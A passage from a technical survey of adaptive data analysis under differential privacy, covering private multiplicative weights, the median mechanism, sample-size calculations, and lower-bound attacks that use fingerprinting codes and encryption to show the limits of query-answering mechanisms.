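The rest is a union bound. Each possible transcript contains k fixed queries, so the sample misrepresents at least one of them by more than α with probability at most 2k·exp(−2α²n), as for any queries fixed in advance. The probability that this happens for any of the possible transcripts is at most

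(k/α)^m · 2k·exp(−2α²n).

This is at most β when

n ≥ ( m·ln(k/α) + ln(2k/β) ) / (2α²).

Since every answer is within α of the empirical one, all k answers are then within 2α of the population answers. With m = 4·ln|X|/α², the first term is 2·ln|X|·ln(k/α)/α⁴. If the analyst does use randomness, the argument applies separately to each possible set of random choices, and so to their average.

The brute-force bound for plain empirical answers used the same reasoning, but its tree of possible interactions branched at every query, whereas the tree with a proxy branches only at updates. Without noise, the required sample size is of order log|X|·log(k)/α⁴ instead of √(log|X|)·log(k)/α³. Dwork and colleagues had obtained the same rate for private multiplicative weights with noise and δ = 0.

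The majority-vote attack shows how little a transcript can contain. On the coin-flip data with 10,000 rows and 10,000 features, a noiseless mechanism with a threshold of 0.05 starts from a uniform proxy that happens to equal the population, so the proxy's answer to every question about a single feature is 1/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that any of the 10,000 empirical answers differs from 1/2 by more than 0.05 is below 10⁻¹⁷. Almost every possible sample therefore leads to the same transcript, with an empty list of updates. The analyst has no reason to flip any feature, and the final vote scores about 50% on both the sample and the population.

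This success depends on the starting point. If each feature independently agreed with the label 60% of the time, the proxy would start off wrong by about 0.1 on each of the 10,000 queries. Nearly all of them would trigger updates, because correcting the proxy for one feature does not improve its answer for an unrelated feature.

The description-length argument, like the proof by Bayes' rule for private algorithms with δ = 0, applies to much more than means. If an algorithm has at most N possible outputs, and a random sample is misleading for each fixed output with probability at most β, then the sample is misleading for the output the algorithm actually produces with probability at most N·β. This holds even if the data points are not independent.

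Neither this condition nor differential privacy implies the other. An algorithm with a one-bit output can use that bit to reveal whether a particular person has a disease, which differential privacy forbids, and a private algorithm can have an output of any length. Dwork and colleagues analysed both conditions using max-information, the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the output can raise the probability of any sample. An ε-private algorithm with δ = 0 has a max-information of at most about 1.44·εn bits. If an algorithm's output fits into b bits, its approximate max-information, which ignores events of total probability β, is at most b + log₂(1/β). These amounts add up when an analyst chooses each algorithm after seeing the outputs of earlier ones, so an analysis may mix private steps with steps that have short outputs.

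### The median mechanism

The idea of answering from a public guess and correcting it only when necessary is slightly older than private multiplicative weights. In 2008 Avrim Blum, Katrina Ligett and Aaron Roth showed that a private algorithm can answer a huge number of queries accurately, but their algorithm needed the complete list of queries in advance. Roth and Tim Roughgarden then introduced the median mechanism, which accepts queries one at a time.

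The median mechanism keeps a collection of small hypothetical datasets instead of a single distribution. The collection starts with every possible dataset of size about log(k)/α². For each query, the mechanism computes the answer on every dataset in the collection and takes the median. If the median is close to the empirical answer, the mechanism returns the median. Otherwise it returns the empirical answer, with noise or rounding, and removes all hypothetical datasets that disagree with this answer.

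When the median is clearly too high, so are the answers of at least half the datasets in the collection, so each update removes at least half of them. The collection starts with |X|^(log(k)/α²) datasets and never becomes empty, because for any k queries some dataset of size log(k)/α² agrees with the real sample on all of them to within α. There can therefore be at most log|X|·log(k)/α² updates, with logarithms to base 2. Dwork and colleagues wrote out the description-length proof for this mechanism. Private multiplicative weights gives a better bound because it avoids the additional factor of log k.

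The median mechanism works for any function of the sample that changes by at most 1/n when one data point changes, whereas private multiplicative weights works only for averages. But the median mechanism's collection is very large, and Bassily and colleagues give the mechanism's running time per query as polynomial in |X|^n.

The following table compares the mechanisms when each data point consists of d yes-or-no attributes. There are 2^d possible data points, so log|X| is proportional to d. The sample sizes omit constants and the dependence on β and δ.

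| Mechanism | Queries | Sample size | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | Averages and other functions that one data point changes by at most 1/n | √k/α² | One pass over the sample |
| Private multiplicative weights | Averages | √d·log(k)/α³ | Proportional to 2^d |
| The same without noise | Averages | d·log(k)/α⁴ | Proportional to 2^d |
| Median mechanism, with noise | Any function that one data point changes by at most 1/n | d·log(k)/α³ | Polynomial in 2^(dn) |

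### Fitting models and publishing synthetic data

Analysts often want the parameters that minimise a loss, such as the coefficients of a linear or logistic regression, rather than an average. Ullman (2015) extended private multiplicative weights to these queries for losses that are convex in the parameters θ. The mechanism first finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss on the proxy. It then tests privately whether θ̂ is also nearly optimal on the sample, and returns θ̂ if it is. Otherwise, it uses an existing private algorithm for a single minimisation problem to find and return better parameters.

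The difficulty is the update, since the reweighting rule needs a query on which the proxy gives a wrong average, and a minimisation problem is not an average. Ullman constructs one from the gradient of the loss. For each possible data point x, let

u(x) = ⟨θ − θ̂, ∇ℓ(θ̂; x)⟩,

where ℓ(θ̂; x) is the loss of θ̂ at x. This is the rate at which the loss at x changes when the parameters start to move from θ̂ towards θ. On the proxy the average of u is zero or more, because θ̂ is optimal there and no direction reduces the average loss. On the sample, moving from θ̂ to θ does reduce the average loss. By convexity the average of u is then negative, and at least as far below zero as the reduction in loss. The proxy's average of u is therefore too high by at least the amount of loss that θ saves. An update that lowers the weight of points with large u brings the proxy closer to the data, and the relative-entropy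 argument limits the number of updates as before. (Here too, the printed pseudocode has the opposite sign.)

For losses that change at a bounded rate, with d parameters in a ball of radius 1, Bassily and colleagues combine this mechanism with their transfer theorem. Solving k problems to population accuracy α then requires a sample of order √(log|X|)·(√d + log k)/α³. Running a private single-problem algorithm k times would require a sample of order √(dk)/α².

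The proxy can also be published as synthetic data, which analysts can work on with their usual software. If the queries are known in advance, Hardt and Rothblum suggest going through the list repeatedly until a complete pass produces no update. The proxy then answers every query on the list accurately, and the mechanism can publish it or a random sample from it. According to *Differentially Private Algorithms for Linear Queries via Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024), many established methods for privately answering large numbers of queries with synthetic data build on private multiplicative weights. A fixed error of α is of little use when the true answer is smaller than α, and in *PREM*, Ghazi, Guzmán and colleagues (2025) developed a variant for synthetic data that bounds the relative error.

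### Running time

To answer a query, the mechanism averages it over the proxy, which means evaluating it at every possible data point. An update changes every weight. Both steps take time proportional to |X|, even if the sample is small. Hardt and Rothblum point out that the memory can be much smaller, because the mechanism can recompute each weight from the list of updates as needed, but it must still visit every point.

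With 20 yes-or-no attributes there are about a million possible data points, which is manageable, but with 40 there are about 10¹², and each further attribute doubles the number. Earlier private mechanisms for large numbers of queries were even slower. Hardt and Rothblum's was the first to answer them interactively in time linear in |X| with an accuracy guarantee for every dataset. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, any private mechanism that must answer many more than n² arbitrary adaptive queries needs exponential time in the worst case. Ullman (2015) reports that private multiplicative weights has performed well in practice on data with few dimensions, where it is simple to program and easy to run in parallel.

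## When the answers stop carrying information

Differential privacy limits what the answers reveal about any one data point, but it sets no minimum for what they reveal about the population. In the extreme case, a mechanism that replies 1/2 to every query is perfectly private but uninformative, because the analyst could have produced its answers without the data. Laplace noise and private multiplicative weights both approach this extreme when the sample is too small for the chosen number of queries, error and ε. The mechanism still returns numbers and the privacy proof still holds, so there is no visible sign of failure.

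Accurate answers can be uninformative too. Hardt and Rothblum point out that most possible databases resemble a uniformly random one. A mechanism could therefore use a randomly generated database instead of the real data and still answer fairly accurately in most cases. An answer is informative only if it improves on the analyst's best guess without the data.

### Noise wider than the range of answers

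Suppose n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1. If the privacy losses from each query are simply added, the Laplace scale for k queries is k/(nε), which is 0.1 for 100 queries and 1.0 for 1,000. A scale of 1.0 is as wide as the whole range of possible answers. Advanced composition with δ = 10⁻⁶ lowers the scale for 1,000 queries to about 0.17.

Suppose an analyst considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely before seeing an answer. Guessing 1/2 every time gives a root-mean-square error of 0.289. The last column of the table shows the error if the analyst instead takes the noisy answer, with the smaller of the two scales, and moves it towards 1/2 by the best fixed proportion. The further this error is below 0.289, the more useful the answer is.

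| Queries (k) | Scale, simple addition | Scale, advanced composition | Remaining error (0.289 without data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.072 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.183 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.53 | 0.269 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1.7 | 0.287 |

Each answer is still useful with 1,000 queries, but with 100,000 the answers are practically useless. Even with 1,000 queries, an answer that stands out from the rest probably does so because of its noise, since the 95% bound on the largest of the 1,000 noise values is 1.65.

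The sampling error of an exact answer is much smaller, about 1/(2√n), or 0.005 here. With simple addition, the standard deviation of the noise exceeds the sampling error once the mechanism has to allow for four queries. With advanced composition and 1,000 queries, it is 47 times the sampling error. For a fixed ε, the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the sampling error only in proportion to 1/√n, so this ratio falls to 4.7 with a million data points.

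An analyst who gets such noisy answers can't overfit much. Rogers and colleagues explain that heavy noise makes the choice of the next query almost independent of the data. In the majority-vote attack with 10,000 rows and noise of scale 1.0, the analyst would turn 49.8% of the features the wrong way, about what tossing a coin for each would give. The final classifier would score close to 50% on both the sample and the population. A small gap between sample and population scores is therefore no evidence that a mechanism works well.

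If the mechanism publishes n, k, ε and δ, the analyst can detect this problem before asking anything, because the noise scale depends only on those values. Otherwise, the analyst can check how many answers fall below 0 or above 1. At scale 1.0, between 61% and 68% of them do, whatever the true values are, so a mechanism that moves such answers to the nearest end of the range will return exactly 0 or exactly 1 most of the time. At scale 0.17, only about 5% of answers fall outside the range when the true value is 1/2. The analyst can also ask for the mean of a function that equals 1/2 on every data point. The difference between the answer and 1/2 is the noise, though this test uses up one query.

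### A proxy that never changes

Private multiplicative weights fails less visibly, because its answers always lie between 0 and 1 and agree with one another. The threshold for an update has to be well above the noise in the tests, and with a small sample it may exceed any error the proxy could make. No test then fails, so every answer comes from the initial uniform distribution.

The published parameters of Hardt and Rothblum give an extreme example. They set the noise scale to

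σ = 10·ln(1/δ)·(ln|X|)^(1/4) / (√n·ε)

and the threshold to 4σ·(ln k + ln(1/β)). For n = 10,000, ε = 0.1, δ = 10⁻⁶, β = 0.05, a million queries and records of 20 yes-or-no attributes, σ is about 27 and the threshold about 1,800. No error can exceed 1, so the mechanism would never update its proxy. The threshold falls in proportion to 1/√n and would reach 1/2 at about 130 billion data points. These constants serve a proof about growth rates, and nobody should use them as settings.

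Better constants help, but not enough for a sample of this size. Dwork and colleagues give a version of the sparse vector technique for δ = 0 that requires n ≥ 9r·ln(4/β)/(τε), where r is the number of failed tests the mechanism allows, τ is the tolerance for noise in the tests, and β is the failure probability for a single query. With the same n, ε and number of queries, and a total failure probability of 0.05, the tolerance is 0.16 for each update allowed (one per failed test), so it reaches 0.49 with three updates. The uniform proxy answers 1/2 to any question about a single attribute, so its error is at most 1/2 and hardly any test could fail. Three updates would also be far too few to describe a dataset with 20 attributes.

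An analyst can tell from the answers that the proxy has not changed. The answers are exactly 1/2 for the share of smokers, 1/4 for male smokers and, if age is recorded as over or under 50, 1/8 for male smokers over 50. For any query, the analyst can compute the uniform distribution's answer and compare it with the reply.

A reply that matches can still be informative, because the data may be close to uniform. How informative it is depends on the threshold. If the threshold is 0.05 and the noise is small, a reply of 1/2 means that the empirical answer is close to 1/2, which the analyst did not know before. If the threshold is 1,800, the same reply gives the analyst no information about the data.

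The mechanism can make the diagnosis easier by reporting whether each test passed. In *Answering Many Queries with Differential Privacy*, Ullman (2011) notes that the privacy analysis already covers this report, so it adds no privacy loss. The user should also know the threshold, which does not depend on the data.

### A proxy that can no longer change

Once the mechanism has made all the updates its privacy budget allows, it can halt, refuse further queries, or keep answering from a proxy it no longer updates.

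The mechanism should almost never reach its update limit if the limit follows from the relative-entropy bound and the noise is small compared with the threshold. It may reach the limit if the user sets a lower one to save data, or if the threshold is too close to the noise. Suppose the proxy is already perfect and each test adds Laplace noise whose scale equals the threshold. The noise alone then makes 37% of the tests fail, so the mechanism reaches a limit of 5,500 updates after about 15,000 queries. With a threshold of five times the scale, it reaches that limit after about 820,000 queries, and with ten times the scale, only about 45 tests in a million fail by accident. False alarms also damage the proxy, because each one triggers an update that the data do not support.

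The published versions handle the limit differently. The algorithm in *A simple and practical algorithm for differentially private data release* (2010) runs for a fixed number of rounds, then releases either the average of its proxies or the last one, so the proxy stops changing by design. *Pure Differentially Private Query Release via Laplace Input Smoothing* (2026) also averages the successive proxies. Guess and Check, a mechanism by Rogers and colleagues that tests guessed answers on a separate part of the data, attaches an interval to every answer and can widen it as failures accumulate.

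| Version | Limit on updates or failures | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Hardt and Rothblum | n·√(ln\|X\|) updates | The mechanism outputs "failure" and aborts |
| Ullman, 2011 notes | None in the procedure; the analysis expects at most n^(2/3)·(ln\|X\|)^(1/3) | The mechanism continues to update |
| Sparse vector technique, Dwork and colleagues | r failed tests, chosen in advance | The mechanism may halt and accept no more queries |
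| *A simple and practical algorithm for differentially private data release* | A fixed number of rounds | The released proxy answers all later queries |
| Guess and Check, Rogers and colleagues | No fixed number | The intervals grow until they say nothing, or the mechanism returns an empty answer and stops |

Halting is inconvenient, but it avoids giving the analyst misleading answers. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) warns that, in other settings, refusing a query because its answer would compromise someone's privacy can itself reveal information. Here the decision to halt depends only on the number of failed tests, which the privacy analysis already covers.

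A frozen proxy is more dangerous because its answers look the same as before. In the earlier example of four types, 70% of the sample is type A. If the mechanism can make only five updates, an analyst who keeps asking for the share of type A receives the exact answer, 0.7, the first five times. After that, every request returns the frozen proxy's answer, 0.355, and no test will correct it.

The analyst can detect this by comparing the proxy with the answers that the mechanism released when it made its updates. If the proxy now gives 0.355 for a query whose released answer was 0.7, it is not accurate to within the threshold. To repair the proxy, *A simple and practical algorithm for differentially private data release* recommends reapplying the update rule with all earlier measurements for as long as the proxy reflects any of them poorly. Both the comparison and the repair use only public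 information. The repair makes the proxy consistent with the released answers, but it adds no information about questions unrelated to the earlier measurements.

### How much data private multiplicative weights needs

Growth rates can greatly understate the sample size needed. In an example from Ullman's notes, each of n people answers d yes-or-no questions, and the analyst asks, for every subset of the questions, what share of people answered yes to all of them, which makes 2^d queries. Laplace noise with simple addition is useful only if n is far above 2^d, while the algorithm of Blum, Ligett and Roth requires only that n be far above d². For d = 20, 2^d is about a million and d² is 400. But Ullman also gives a bound on the second algorithm's error with explicit constants, which he did not try to optimise. With ε = 0.1, this bound falls below 1/2 only when n reaches about 3.9 million.

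A similar calculation works for private multiplicative weights. Suppose each record has 20 yes-or-no attributes, and the analyst asks a million queries and wants 95% confidence that all the answers are within the allowed error of 0.1.

1. There are 2²⁰ possible data points, so ln|X| is 13.86. The limit of 4·ln|X|/α² updates, which also appears in *Iterative Constructions and Private Data Release* (2011), is about 5,500.
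2. For positive δ, the sparse vector theorem of Dwork and colleagues requires n ≥ (√512 + 1)·√(r·ln(2/δ))·ln(4/β)/(τε).
3. With r = 5,545, τ = ε = 0.05, δ = 10⁻⁶ and β = 5 × 10⁻⁸ for each query, the result is about 49 million data points.

The figure of 49 million is only a rough guide. It is too low in that it leaves no room for the threshold itself. To keep every passed answer within 0.1 of the empirical one, while ensuring that every failed test reflects an error of at least 0.05, τ must be 0.025 and r about 22,000, which raises the figure to 195 million. With the original transfer theorems of Dwork and colleagues, which require a smaller ε, the first calculation gives about 0.7 billion for δ = 0 and 2 billion for positive δ. However, the larger step size from Hoeffding's lemma reduces the number of updates by a factor of eight, which lowers the 49 million to 17 million.

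With this much data, a user may not need a special mechanism at all. For each possible data point x, the share of x in the sample differs from its share P(x) in the population by at most √(P(x)/n) on average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these differences add up to at most √(|X|/n). Half of their sum is the total variation distance between the sample and the population, which is also the largest amount by which any statistical query can overfit. Its expected value is therefore at most

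½·√(|X|/n).

For 20-bit records this is 0.1 at n = 25·2²⁰, or about 26 million. The actual distance exceeds its expected value by more than 0.001 with probability below 10⁻²². Dwork and colleagues remark that when a sample is large enough to be accurate for every function in a class, it doesn't matter whether the analyst chooses among them adaptively. A mechanism with 26 million records could return exact empirical answers to any number of queries.

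Independent noise needs even less data in this example. By the bound of Jung and colleagues for Gaussian noise, answering a million queries with an error of 0.1 takes about 10 million data points. The requirement reaches 26 million at around six million queries, and with that much data exact answers are safe anyway. By these calculations, either independent noise or exact answers need less data than private multiplicative weights for 20-bit records at any number of queries, although better constants could change this.

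As records get longer, private multiplicative weights soon requires a smaller sample than exact answers do. Each additional attribute doubles the sample size at which exact answers are safe for every query, but the sample size required by private multiplicative weights grows only with the square root of the number of attributes. The table starts from the 49 million and assumes a computer that evaluates a query at a billion possible data points per second.

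| Attributes | Exact answers safe for every query | Private multiplicative weights, a million queries | Time for one pass over the proxy per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26 million | 49 million | 17 minutes in total |
| 25 | 840 million | 55 million | 9 hours in total |
| 30 | 27 billion | 60 million | 12 days in total |
| 40 | 27 trillion | 69 million | 35 years in total |

With these constants, the two methods break even at about 21 attributes, or at about 27 with the least favourable figure, the 2 billion. By then, running time has started to matter. At 40 attributes, a single query takes 18 minutes, and storing the weights at eight bytes each takes almost nine terabytes.

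Hardt and Rothblum offer a shortcut for populations in which no single data point makes up a large share. The mechanism draws a random subset of the possible data points and keeps weights only for those. However, the accuracy guarantee then covers only queries fixed in advance, so the shortcut does not help an adaptive analyst.

Private multiplicative weights still needs the least data within a certain range. For a billion queries about records with 25 attributes, the same formulas give about 75 million data points for private multiplicative weights, 375 million for Gaussian noise and 840 million for exact answers. The queries would take about a year on one such computer, or nine hours on a thousand. Programs that search for patterns do run queries on this scale, though a person could not.

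### What a mechanism can say about its errors

The mechanism cannot give the user the simplest warning, which would be the true error of each answer. It cannot calculate the error on the population, and reporting the error on the sample would reveal the exact empirical answer. Reporting the size of the sample error without its sign would not help, because it would leave only two candidates for the empirical answer. For a yes-or-no query, the empirical answer must be a multiple of 1/n, which usually rules out one of the two.

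Even a single comparison made without noise can reveal a person's record. Ullman considers a proxy that answers 0 to a query whose empirical answer is exactly the threshold. The test passes, and the mechanism returns 0. If one person's record changes and the empirical answer rises by 1/n, the test fails and the mechanism returns a noisy value near the threshold. Anyone who knows all the other records can tell from the reply which of the two records is in the dataset.

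Announcing the scale of the noise is harmless if the scale is the same for all samples, as it is for ordinary Laplace and Gaussian noise. But Feldman and Steinke calibrate noise to the variance of the query, and announcing that scale can reveal information about the sample. For a yes-or-no query with empirical answer p, the sample variance is p(1 − p), so an analyst who learned the exact scale could often narrow the answer to two values, p and 1 − p.

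A mechanism can, however, report its largest error so far if it adds noise. With the transcript fixed, changing one data point changes the largest difference between an answer and its empirical value by at most 1/n. Laplace noise of scale 1/(nε₁) therefore makes the report private and adds ε₁ to the total privacy loss. For n = 10,000 and ε₁ = 0.01, the scale is 0.01, and the report is within 0.03 of the actual largest difference with 95% probability. One report is enough to detect a frozen proxy that is off by 0.3. By the result of Bassily and colleagues, the report also indicates the size of the error on the population.

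### Making the answers informative again

Asking fewer queries helps most with independent noise. Under advanced composition, asking a quarter as many queries halves the noise. For private multiplicative weights the saving is small, since cutting the queries from a million to a thousand lowers the required sample size by only 38%. The user has to set the lower number before the first query, because stopping early does not remove noise from answers already given.

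Allowing a larger error helps private multiplicative weights much more, because its required sample size grows with 1/α³. Doubling the error from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces that size from 49 million to about 6 million. Coarser records also help. Recording age by decade instead of by year saves about three bits per record, which cuts both the running time and the sample size for safe exact answers by a factor of about eight.

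The number of rounds can also adapt to the data. *A simple and practical algorithm for differentially private data release* suggests starting with a very small ε and asking queries until the signal falls below the noise. If privacy budget remains, the algorithm doubles ε and starts again. Because of the doubling, all the runs together use at most about twice as much budget as the last one.

A better starting distribution reduces the number of updates. The factor ln|X| in the update bound is the largest possible relative entropy between the sample and a uniform proxy. If a census or an earlier survey provides a starting distribution with a relative entropy of 0.5 instead of 13.86, the limit falls from about 5,500 updates to 200, and the number of data points needed falls from 49 million to about 9 million. The starting distribution must not come from the sample itself, and it must give every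 possible data point some weight, because multiplicative updates can't make a zero weight positive. Mixing in 1% of the uniform distribution ensures this and adds at most about 0.01 to the relative entropy.

More data helps both mechanisms. With 1,000 queries and ε = 0.1, going from 10,000 to 100,000 data points reduces the Laplace scale from 0.17 to 0.017. *Differential Privacy for Growing Databases* modifies private multiplicative weights for datasets that receive new records over time. A user whose mechanism has run out of updates can also collect a separate sample and start a new mechanism on it. The new mechanism can start from the frozen proxy, since the proxy is public and independent of the new data, which avoids repeating the old mechanism's updates.

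## What no mechanism can do, and which assumptions help

Laplace and Gaussian noise support about n² adaptive queries at a fixed error. Private multiplicative weights supports far more, but its running time is proportional to |X|. In the worst case, no other mechanism can do much better. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) describes an analyst that forces every efficient mechanism into a wrong answer within about n³ queries. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) reduces the number to about n². Both attacks use the answers to identify which data points are in the sample, and both need a population built for the purpose, so better results may be possible under other assumptions.

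### Identifying the sample from accurate answers

The attacks use fingerprinting codes, which Dan Boneh and James Shaw introduced for tracing pirated films and software. A distributor puts a different pattern of marks into each customer's copy. Several customers may mix their copies to disguise the source, but wherever all their copies carry the same mark, the pirated copy carries it too. The code lets the distributor use these shared marks to identify at least one of the pirates.

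In the attack, the customers are the points of the population and the pirates are the data points in the sample. The population is uniform over N = 2000n numbered points. Each query gives every point a random value, and the mechanism's answer corresponds to the pirated copy. If all the sample points have a high value, the whole population may too, so an accurate mechanism must give a high answer. Its answers are therefore correlated with the values at the sample points.

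Steinke and Ullman use the values +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Their analyst repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a number p between 0 and 1, favouring values near the two ends. Give each population point the value +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise.
2. Send this query and round the answer to a = +1 or a = −1.
3. Update a score for every population point. Add a·√((1−p)/p) if the point's value was +1, and subtract a·√(p/(1−p)) if it was −1.
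4. If a point's score passes a threshold, conclude that it is in the sample and give it the value 0 in all later queries.

Suppose for now that the mechanism uses only each query's values at the sample points. For any other point, each change in score has mean 0 and variance at most 1, so after ℓ queries the score is typically no larger than about √ℓ. The scores of the sample points drift upwards. For example, if the mechanism always returned the query's value at the same sample point, that point's score would rise by 2·√(p(1−p)) per query, or about 0.64 on average. Steinke and Ullman prove that under any accurate mechanism the total score of the sample rises by at least a constant per query, however the correlation is spread over the n points. The average score of a sample point is then of order ℓ/n, which exceeds √ℓ once ℓ is larger than about n².

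A mechanism could be designed to hide the sample by giving a wrong answer whenever all the sample points agree. To prevent this, at least three quarters of the queries give every population point the same value. The mechanism can't distinguish these queries from the ones on which only the sample points agree, so it would get many of them wrong too.

The points the analyst removes make up less than 1/500 of the population, so the population answers hardly change. Once the analyst has removed the whole sample, every query is 0 on all the data the mechanism holds, but its population answer may be close to +1 or −1, so the mechanism can do no better than guess.

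Hardt and Ullman's earlier attack finds only one sample point per code and uses about n² queries for each, so it needs about n³ queries in total. When at most 500 sample points are left to find, it finishes with a single query that separates the sample from the population. The analyst tosses a coin. On heads, the query is 0 everywhere. On tails, it is 1 on a random 1/500 of the population, except at the points already identified. With probability about 37%, the tails query is also 0 on all the remaining sample points, so the mechanism has no way to distinguish it from the heads query. The two population answers differ by at least 0.0015, so no reply is within 1/2000 of both, and the mechanism fails with probability at least about 18%.

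Steinke and Ullman's attack rules out even much weaker guarantees. On a scale from 0 to 1, always answering 1/2 gives an error of at most 0.5. After order n² queries, no efficient mechanism can guarantee an error of 0.495, even on only slightly more than half the queries. But with the parameters in the published proof, the attack needs about 4 million times n² queries, or 4 trillion for a sample of 1,000. The result is therefore about growth rates, although the much simpler majority-vote attack already shows growth with n² for Gaussian noise at realistic sample sizes.

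The same method can be used to attack privacy. Suppose the analyst knows 2n candidate records, a random half of which are in the dataset. If an efficient mechanism answers order n² adaptive queries accurately on the dataset, the analyst can reconstruct the dataset with at most about 1% errors. Adding noise gives both accuracy and differential privacy for up to roughly n² queries. Beyond that, no efficient mechanism can be both accurate and even minimally private. Steinke and Ullman conclude that efficient mechanisms for arbitrary adaptive queries "may as well be differentially private".

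### Hiding the query outside the sample

Hardt and Ullman call a mechanism natural if its answer to a query q depends only on the values q(x₁), …, q(xₙ) at the sample points, apart from its own random choices and the earlier interaction. Mechanisms that add noise to empirical answers or answer from random subsamples are natural. Private multiplicative weights is not, because it evaluates each query at every possible data point.

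Without further measures, the attack defeats only natural mechanisms. If X consists of just the N numbered points, private multiplicative weights starts from the uniform distribution, which is exactly the population, and its answers are perfect. The analyst therefore has to hide the query's values outside the sample, and does so by encryption:

1. Give each population point its own secret key. A data point now consists of a number i and the key of point i.
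2. To ask a query with the value cᵢ at point i, encrypt each cᵢ with the key of point i and write all N encrypted values into the definition of the query.
3. Define the query's value at a data point as the result of decrypting the i-th encrypted value with the key in that data point.

The mechanism can evaluate the query on its sample, which contains the necessary keys, but for every other population point it has only the encrypted value. The proof compares this attack with an imaginary one in which all the encrypted values outside the sample are encryptions of 0. If the attack's success differed noticeably between the two, the mechanism and the analyst together would be an efficient program for breaking the encryption. In the imaginary attack, the queries contain no information about values outside the sample, so every mechanism behaves like a natural one.

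### The computational and information-theoretic limits

Secure encryption of this kind exists if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Under this standard assumption, no mechanism whose running time is polynomial in n and in d, the number of bits per record, can answer more than order n² adaptive queries. This holds even for short records, as long as 2^d grows faster than any power of n. Some such condition is necessary because exact answers are safe when n is much larger than 2^d.

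The computational limit explains why Laplace noise needs a sample of order √k to answer k queries: no efficient mechanism can improve on this growth. Private multiplicative weights can answer more than n² queries because it runs for time proportional to 2^d, which is long enough to try every possible key.

The information-theoretic limit applies even to mechanisms with unlimited computing power. The analyst replaces the encryption with a one-time pad, which combines each secret bit with a random key bit that is used only once. No amount of computation can break it, but every query uses up one key bit per population point, so each record must contain about n² bits. For records this long, every mechanism fails after order n² queries. This is consistent with the sample size for private multiplicative weights, which is of order √(log|X|)·log(k) at a fixed error and therefore requires more than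 n data points when log|X| is about n².

For shorter records, private multiplicative weights can answer a number of queries that grows roughly as exp(n/√(log|X|)). Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues report in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (2026) that Xin Lyu and Kunal Talwar, who studied the lower bounds in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (2024), proved this rate to be the best possible. When Bassily and colleagues compared the bounds, it was less clear how the sample size must grow as the error shrinks. They put the lower bound at order min{√k, √(log|X|)}/α, while adding noise requires a sample of order √k/α².

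Hardt and Ullman point out that some real datasets have very long records, such as a genetic study with hundreds of patients and millions of genome positions per patient. With 500 patients, n² is 250,000, so the records are long enough for a limit of this kind to apply. But the theorem only establishes that the mechanism fails on some population with records of this length, and genomes do not contain one-time pads.

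### An analyst who does not know the population

In these attacks the analyst chooses the population, including all the secret keys. Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023), in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model*, object that someone who knows the population completely has little reason to ask questions about it. A researcher normally knows no more about the distribution than the mechanism's designer does. If the limits depended on the analyst's extra knowledge, ordinary analysts might be able to ask many more than n² queries.

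To test this, Nissim and colleagues use what they call a balanced adversary, which is split into a sampler that chooses the distribution and supplies the data, and an analyst that asks the queries. The two cannot communicate after the game starts. Their programs are public, so the mechanism's designer can prepare for both.

The original attack fails in this model because the analyst needs the secret keys to encrypt the queries. Nissim and colleagues instead use identity-based encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message to person i with a single public master key, and only the holder of the i-th secret key can read it. The sampler creates the keys, and each data point consists of i, the master key and the i-th secret key. The analyst first asks for the master key one bit at a time. Each of these queries has the same value on the whole population, so any accurate answer reveals the bit.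 The analyst can then encrypt queries without any secret key, and the fingerprinting attack proceeds as before. It again defeats every efficient mechanism after about n² queries.

A list of N ordinary public keys would also work as a master key, but each record would then have to contain the whole list. Identity-based schemes with much shorter master keys keep the records short, so the attack also rules out mechanisms designed only for short records.

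The balanced attack requires public-key cryptography, a stronger assumption than one-way functions. Nissim and colleagues prove that any balanced attack with the same structure as the known ones needs it, because such an attack would let two parties agree on a secret over a public channel. That is impossible if the eavesdropper has unlimited computing power, so no attack with this structure can defeat a mechanism with unlimited computing power. It therefore remains possible that a slow mechanism could answer far more than n² queries from a balanced analyst, even with long records. Sam Elder's result comes closest to ruling this out, but it applies only to mechanisms that answer with posterior means, which fail after about n⁴ queries.

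The balanced attack removes the analyst's inside knowledge but keeps much of what makes the original attack unrealistic. The population still contains cryptographic keys, and the analyst still tries to make the mechanism fail.

### Why the mechanism needs randomness

The mechanisms that can answer about n² queries on records of any length all add random noise or take random subsamples. Cohen and colleagues proved that no deterministic mechanism, such as one that rounds its answers, can do as well against an analyst with unlimited computing power. Such an analyst can force an error above 0.1 within order n·log n queries, with probability at least 9/10.

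Their attack is easiest to follow for natural mechanisms. The population is uniform over N = 20n points. The mechanism is deterministic and the analyst knows its program, so the analyst can compute how it would answer on each of the Nⁿ possible samples and keep a list of the samples that fit all the answers so far. The analyst then tries to find a query for which any accurate answer eliminates at least a tenth of the list.

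Threshold queries make this possible. Let q_j be 1 on the first j points and 0 on the rest. An accurate answer is near 0 for j = 0 and near 1 for j = N. So for some j in between, most samples on the list lead to an answer of at most 1/2 for q_j, and most lead to an answer above 1/2 for q_(j+1). These two queries differ at only one point, and the mechanism's answer can change only if the sample contains that point. If fewer than 80% of the listed samples contain it, more than 20% lead to the same answer for both queries. Then for at least one of the two queries, no single answer fits more than 90% of the list, and the analyst sends that query.

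At most 1.25n points can be in 80% or more of the listed samples, because each sample has n points. The analyst gives these points the value 1 in every threshold query, which changes the population answers by at most 1/16. When only one sample is left on the list, all its points are in this group. The query that is 1 only on the group then has the same values on the sample as the query that is 1 everywhere. Their population answers are at most 1/16 and exactly 1, so the mechanism gets at least one of them wrong.

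Each answer eliminates at least a tenth of the list, so the attack takes about n·ln(N)/ln(10/9) queries. For n = 10,000 this is about 1.2 million, while n² is 100 million. A deterministic mechanism can come close to the attack's growth rate by rounding empirical answers to the nearest multiple of α, since the union bound over the tree of possible interactions then allows a number of queries proportional to n.

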